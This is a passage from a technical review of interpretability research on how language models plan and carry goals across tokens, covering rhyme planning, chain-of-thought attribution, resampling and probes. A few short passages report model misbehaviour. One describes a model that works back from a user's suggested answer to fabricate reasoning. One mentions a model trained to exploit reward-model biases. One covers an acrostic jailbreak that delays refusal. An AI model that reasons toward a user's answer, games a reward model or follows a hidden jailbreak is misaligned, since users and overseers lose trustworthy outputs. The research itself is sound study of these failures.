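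In ordinary text, stored states seem to contain little information about words far ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes on passages from a large public text collection to predict what three models would write next. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the probes did far better at predicting the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average.

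*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's processing of the text before its output carries about later tokens. It also found that how far ahead this information extends depends on the task. The information faded quickly in tasks based on an artificial grammar, but held steady or rose beyond the next token in path-finding tasks. Like a probe, this measure does not show that the model uses the information.

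### Three ways a goal can persist

A model can keep to a goal over many tokens in at least three ways:

- **Stored:** the model forms the goal at one position, and later passes read it from there.
- **Worked out afresh:** each pass derives the goal again from the same source, such as the prompt.
- **Written:** the text itself states the goal or leads up to it, and later passes read those words as they would a user's.

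Attention carries the information between positions in all three cases, so an edge from an early position to a late one fits any of them. The rhyming couplet allows a cleaner comparison. Suppose the model has written all but the last word of the second line, and a researcher keeps those words fixed while making one of three changes. Each account predicts a different set of results:

| Change | Stored at the line break | Worked out afresh from the first line | Written into the second line |
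|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the state at the line break with one for another rhyme | New rhyme | Old rhyme | Old rhyme |
| Stop the second line from reading the words of the first, but let it read the line break | Old rhyme | No rhyme | Old rhyme |
| Delete the first line and the line break, and run the second line alone | No rhyme | No rhyme | Old rhyme |

Lindsey and colleagues made the first of these changes to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the last word changed, which supports the storage explanation. The "rabbit" features were also inactive at later positions, which is evidence against the model working out the word again at each token, as far as the transcoder can show. But storage can't fully explain the result, because the same stored state led to several different endings, and the wording of the line narrowed them down. The couplet is therefore evidence that the model stored a goal, which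 its own words then reinforced, over a distance of seven tokens.

Other models give different results. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to use the state at the rhyme word itself as they write, while Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui traced how the rhyme gets there by replacing the state at the rhyme word one layer at a time. The effect was strong in early layers and dropped sharply around layer 30. Around the same layer, replacing the state at the line break began to have the effect instead, and doing so in layer 33 redirected 63 percent of completions.

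The researchers then looked for the attention heads that copy the information across. Changing the outputs of the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word did almost nothing, but changing five heads redirected 46 percent of completions. In a stricter test, they changed only what those heads had read from the rhyme word, which redirected 57 percent. The test shows a route by which a goal can be stored, but not how later passes use it.

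### When the goal is already in the text

In the couplet, the word "rabbit" appears nowhere until the model writes it. But in the cos(23423) problem, the user had suggested the final answer, 4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked back from it to get 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, the model divided the 4 by 5, taking the 5 partly from the prompt and partly from its own phrase "Multiplying this by 5".

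The model needs no stored plan to do this, because every later pass can read the 4 in the user's message. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. In a comparison case, the model was given a square root it could calculate, and it always reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

This experiment shows that the reasoning depends on the suggestion, but it doesn't show when the model used the suggestion. The model might have calculated 0.8 early and stored it, or done the division only when it needed the digit. To find out, a researcher could change the suggested 4 to a 3 only for the pass that writes the digit, leaving all the states in between unchanged. If the model then wrote 0.6, it must have read the suggestion directly in that pass. If it still wrote 0.8, it was probably using something stored in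 between. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion at all, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

Later passes can use the model's own words as a source in the same way. In one jailbreak, the user hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words. The model spelled out the word, but its features for making a bomb stayed inactive, and it did not identify the request until it had written "To make a bomb". Strongly activating one of those features earlier, at the word "BOMB", allowed the model to refuse immediately.

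A hidden goal, by contrast, may not need to be stored or written out in the text. Researchers trained a model to exploit a reward model's biases, and one feature for those biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the topic. Without the dialogue format, the same questions and statements activated it only once. The model can apparently regenerate this goal wherever the format appears. A researcher could test this by suppressing the feature at a single position and checking whether it returns at the next one.

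### A graph for each reasoning step

Longer text rarely has a single target as clear as a rhyme. Researchers therefore mostly study chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They divide this reasoning into steps or sentences.

The method closest to ordinary attribution graphs builds a separate graph for each step in a model's chain of thought. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first released in October 2025, applies it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program reduces each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect. A classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

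The researchers tested it on true-or-false logic, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be an error than a random correct one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Classifier trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
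| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors that simpler methods miss, but most of it is specific to one kind of task. Even on its own task, the classifier is far from a practical error detector, because to catch 95 percent of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it would also have to flag about 80 percent of the correct ones.

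The graphs can also reveal the cause of a mistake. When the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph for that step contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 instead and went on to the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by boosting a feature that was too weak. These two examples show that such features can cause errors, but not how often they do.

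This method examines internal mechanism, but only within a step. The researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in each chain, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number counts as correct, so their data can't show how an error in one step affects the computation in the next. In the repaired example, the input to the later steps included a new line of text, "14 + 7 = 21", and no graph connects those steps to the feature that the researchers changed.

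### Attribution to whole spans

A different approach identifies which earlier tokens mattered for a whole stretch of output, but it works less well when a model reasons before it answers. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on Qwen-3 8B. A standard attribution method ranked 26 percent of the relevant input tokens in its top tenth when the model answered directly, but only 9 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The final answer depends most directly on the reasoning just before it, so the method attributes the answer mostly to that reasoning rather than to the input.

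Their method, FlashTrace, treats a whole span as one target. An attention head carries the vector $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ from position $j$ to position $i$, and $v_j$ is the same whichever position reads it. The total contribution of position $j$ to a span $S$ is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij},$$

so the program calculates $v_j$ once instead of once for every token in the span. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes.

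To trace the credit further back, the program then weights each reasoning token by its importance for the answer and uses the weighted tokens as the next target. Suppose the first round assigns 10 percent of the credit to the prompt and 90 percent to the reasoning, and the next round traces 40 percent of the reasoning's share to the prompt. The prompt's total is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$. Pan and colleagues usually stop after one extra round.

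On four tasks in which the model had to track the values of variables through a long text, FlashTrace found 51 to 76 percent of the relevant tokens, compared with 17 to 25 percent for the best competing method on each task. When the model had to retrieve eight separate items, FlashTrace found under 8 percent of the relevant tokens.

FlashTrace uses the model's internal activity, but its results show only which pieces of text depend on which others. It can show that an answer depended on a sentence in the prompt, but not what the model computed from that sentence, because it has no features. It also assumes that influence flows smoothly through each choice of word when it passes credit through the reasoning. The main tests don't check this assumption, because they remove important input tokens and measure how much less likely the existing reasoning and answer become, without letting the model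 write new reasoning.

### Resampling sentences

Letting the model write a new chain is the central idea of Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a type of model trained to write long chains of thought. To measure the importance of a sentence, they compare two sets of 100 continuations, known as rollouts. One set starts just after the sentence. The other starts just before it, so the model can write something else, and only rollouts that replace it with a sentence of different meaning count. If $A$ is the final answer with sentence $S_i$ in place and $A'$ the answer when the model writes $T_i$ instead, the importance of $S_i$ is

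$$D_{\text{KL}}\!\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right],$$

the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier work influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. The calculations had appeared more influential under an earlier technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. The difference makes sense if the plan largely determines which calculations follow. The model gets the number it needs only by doing the calculation, but once it had chosen that plan, it would probably have done the calculation anyway.

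In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. It first multiplies five digits by four, which would give the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which eventually gives the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at this sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the rise, because it hasn't yet done the conversion.

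Resampling measures dependence between pieces of text but doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. It also can't distinguish a goal written in the text from one stored in the model's internal states, because replacing a sentence changes both its words and all the states computed at their positions. A sentence can also appear unimportant if the model would have reached the same answer another way. The study covers only ten maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains average 144 sentences, and fully analysing one of that length takes about 14,400 rollouts.

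The researchers also used two methods that examine the model's internals. One identifies "receiver heads", which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads often focus on the same sentences, especially those about plans and doubts, and disabling them reduces accuracy more than disabling random heads. The other method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions for each later sentence change. Together, the methods give some evidence about how later text depends on earlier text through attention, but not about what information the attention carries.

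These methods agree only weakly with resampling. Receiver-head scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences. For attention blocking, the correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures a direct effect, while resampling also includes the effects of everything that follows from the new sentence. Blocking attention to a whole sentence may also put the model in a state it would not normally reach.

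### Turning points in a single chain

Resampled chains can be hard to compare because a small change may send the model in a completely different direction. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) therefore keeps the original chain. It also describes *Thought Branches*, a successor to *Thought Anchors* that uses resampling to study how well a step's meaning is preserved across continuations.

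DRTC works in four steps:

1. Find eight pivots, positions where the model is uncertain about the next token or its predictions are shifting.
2. Divide the chain into chunks of 16 tokens.
3. At each pivot, block attention to one earlier chunk in every layer and head, leaving the text and all other positions unchanged.
4. Measure how far this moves the model's predictions along the direction in which they shifted between the first and last pivots.

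The chunk's effect is $(s - s') \cdot g$, where $s$ is the list of log-probabilities for the next token at a pivot, $s'$ is the same list with the chunk blocked, and $g$ is the overall direction. A positive value means the chunk pushed the model in the direction it eventually took.

In a test on 24 problems with four small reasoning models, the top 5 percent of chunks accounted for 23 to 28 percent of the total influence. In 355 of 500 maths problems, blocking the stretches of text that the method had linked to the pivots had a larger effect than blocking random stretches of the same length. But the random stretches could come from anywhere in the chain. If the linked stretches tended to be closer to the pivots, distance could explain part of the difference.

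The rankings also depend heavily on the number of pivots. Rankings computed with four pivots had a median correlation of 0.34 with the original eight-pivot rankings, and those computed with twelve had a median correlation of 0.73. This is a reason for caution about any claim that one chunk steered the model.

DRTC measures dependence between a piece of text and a later decision, but it doesn't identify the circuit, as Chang acknowledges. It blocks only direct reading at the pivot, so information that other positions have already copied from the chunk can still reach the pivot. DRTC could therefore miss a stored goal that had moved to a new position. The method may still be useful for choosing where to build attribution graphs, since it suggests both a target token and the earlier text to examine.

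### Probes for important steps

Removing a step is another way to test whether it matters. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from chains written by five reasoning models, as long as the model could still reach the correct answer and the shortened chain remained plausible. On average, 18 to 31 percent of the steps were enough to meet both conditions. They ordered the deletions by a measure of how strongly each step influenced later ones, which gave shorter chains than random deletion in nine of ten comparisons, though usually by only two to four percentage points.

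The researchers then trained probes to distinguish important steps from removable ones using the model's activations at each step. The probes were right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Another language model that judged the same steps from the text alone was right at most 60 percent of the time. A step's activations depend only on that step and earlier text, so the probes could identify important steps before the model had written anything that relied on them.

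This may not be evidence of a plan. The models always chose the most probable token, so the text up to each step already determined everything that followed. Probes also worked about as well on activations from a different model given the same chain. The information they detect therefore can't be a plan available only to the model that wrote the chain, and may be something any capable model can infer from the text. The researchers also left out steps of intermediate status, which probably made the classification easier.

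Deleting parts of the text tests whether an answer depends on them. The probes show that activations contain information about this dependence, but neither method explains how the model uses a step. Nikankin and colleagues tried to find out what the probes had detected by translating their weights into words, without success. To learn whether the detected activity affects how much the model relies on a step, they would need to change that activity.

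### Whether the passes belong to one reasoner

Links between passes may suggest that a single reasoner persists through a conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2026) argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to at least a "quasi-agent", which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks it is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) considers the search for a physical location a dead end, but thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether such systems have real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

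The experiments fit the idea of a thread fairly well, since the passes of one conversation share its text and stored states. But a unified subject requires much more than causal links. Two novelists who write alternate chapters influence each other constantly and remain two people. Similarly, when one language model continues a chain of thought that another began, the words link passes of two different networks. Stored states add less continuity than they seem to, because another machine running the same model can rebuild them from the text.

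Missing links don't show disunity either. A graph may lack a link because the transcoder missed a feature, pruning removed it or the fixed attention patterns hid it. Even if the link is absent from the model, that shows only that one token didn't depend on one earlier state. A person who finishes a sentence without consulting the plan they made that morning is still the same person. If a shared memory thread unites a quasi-agent, as Chalmers proposes, forward passes that never use a hidden plan could still belong to the same quasi-agent.
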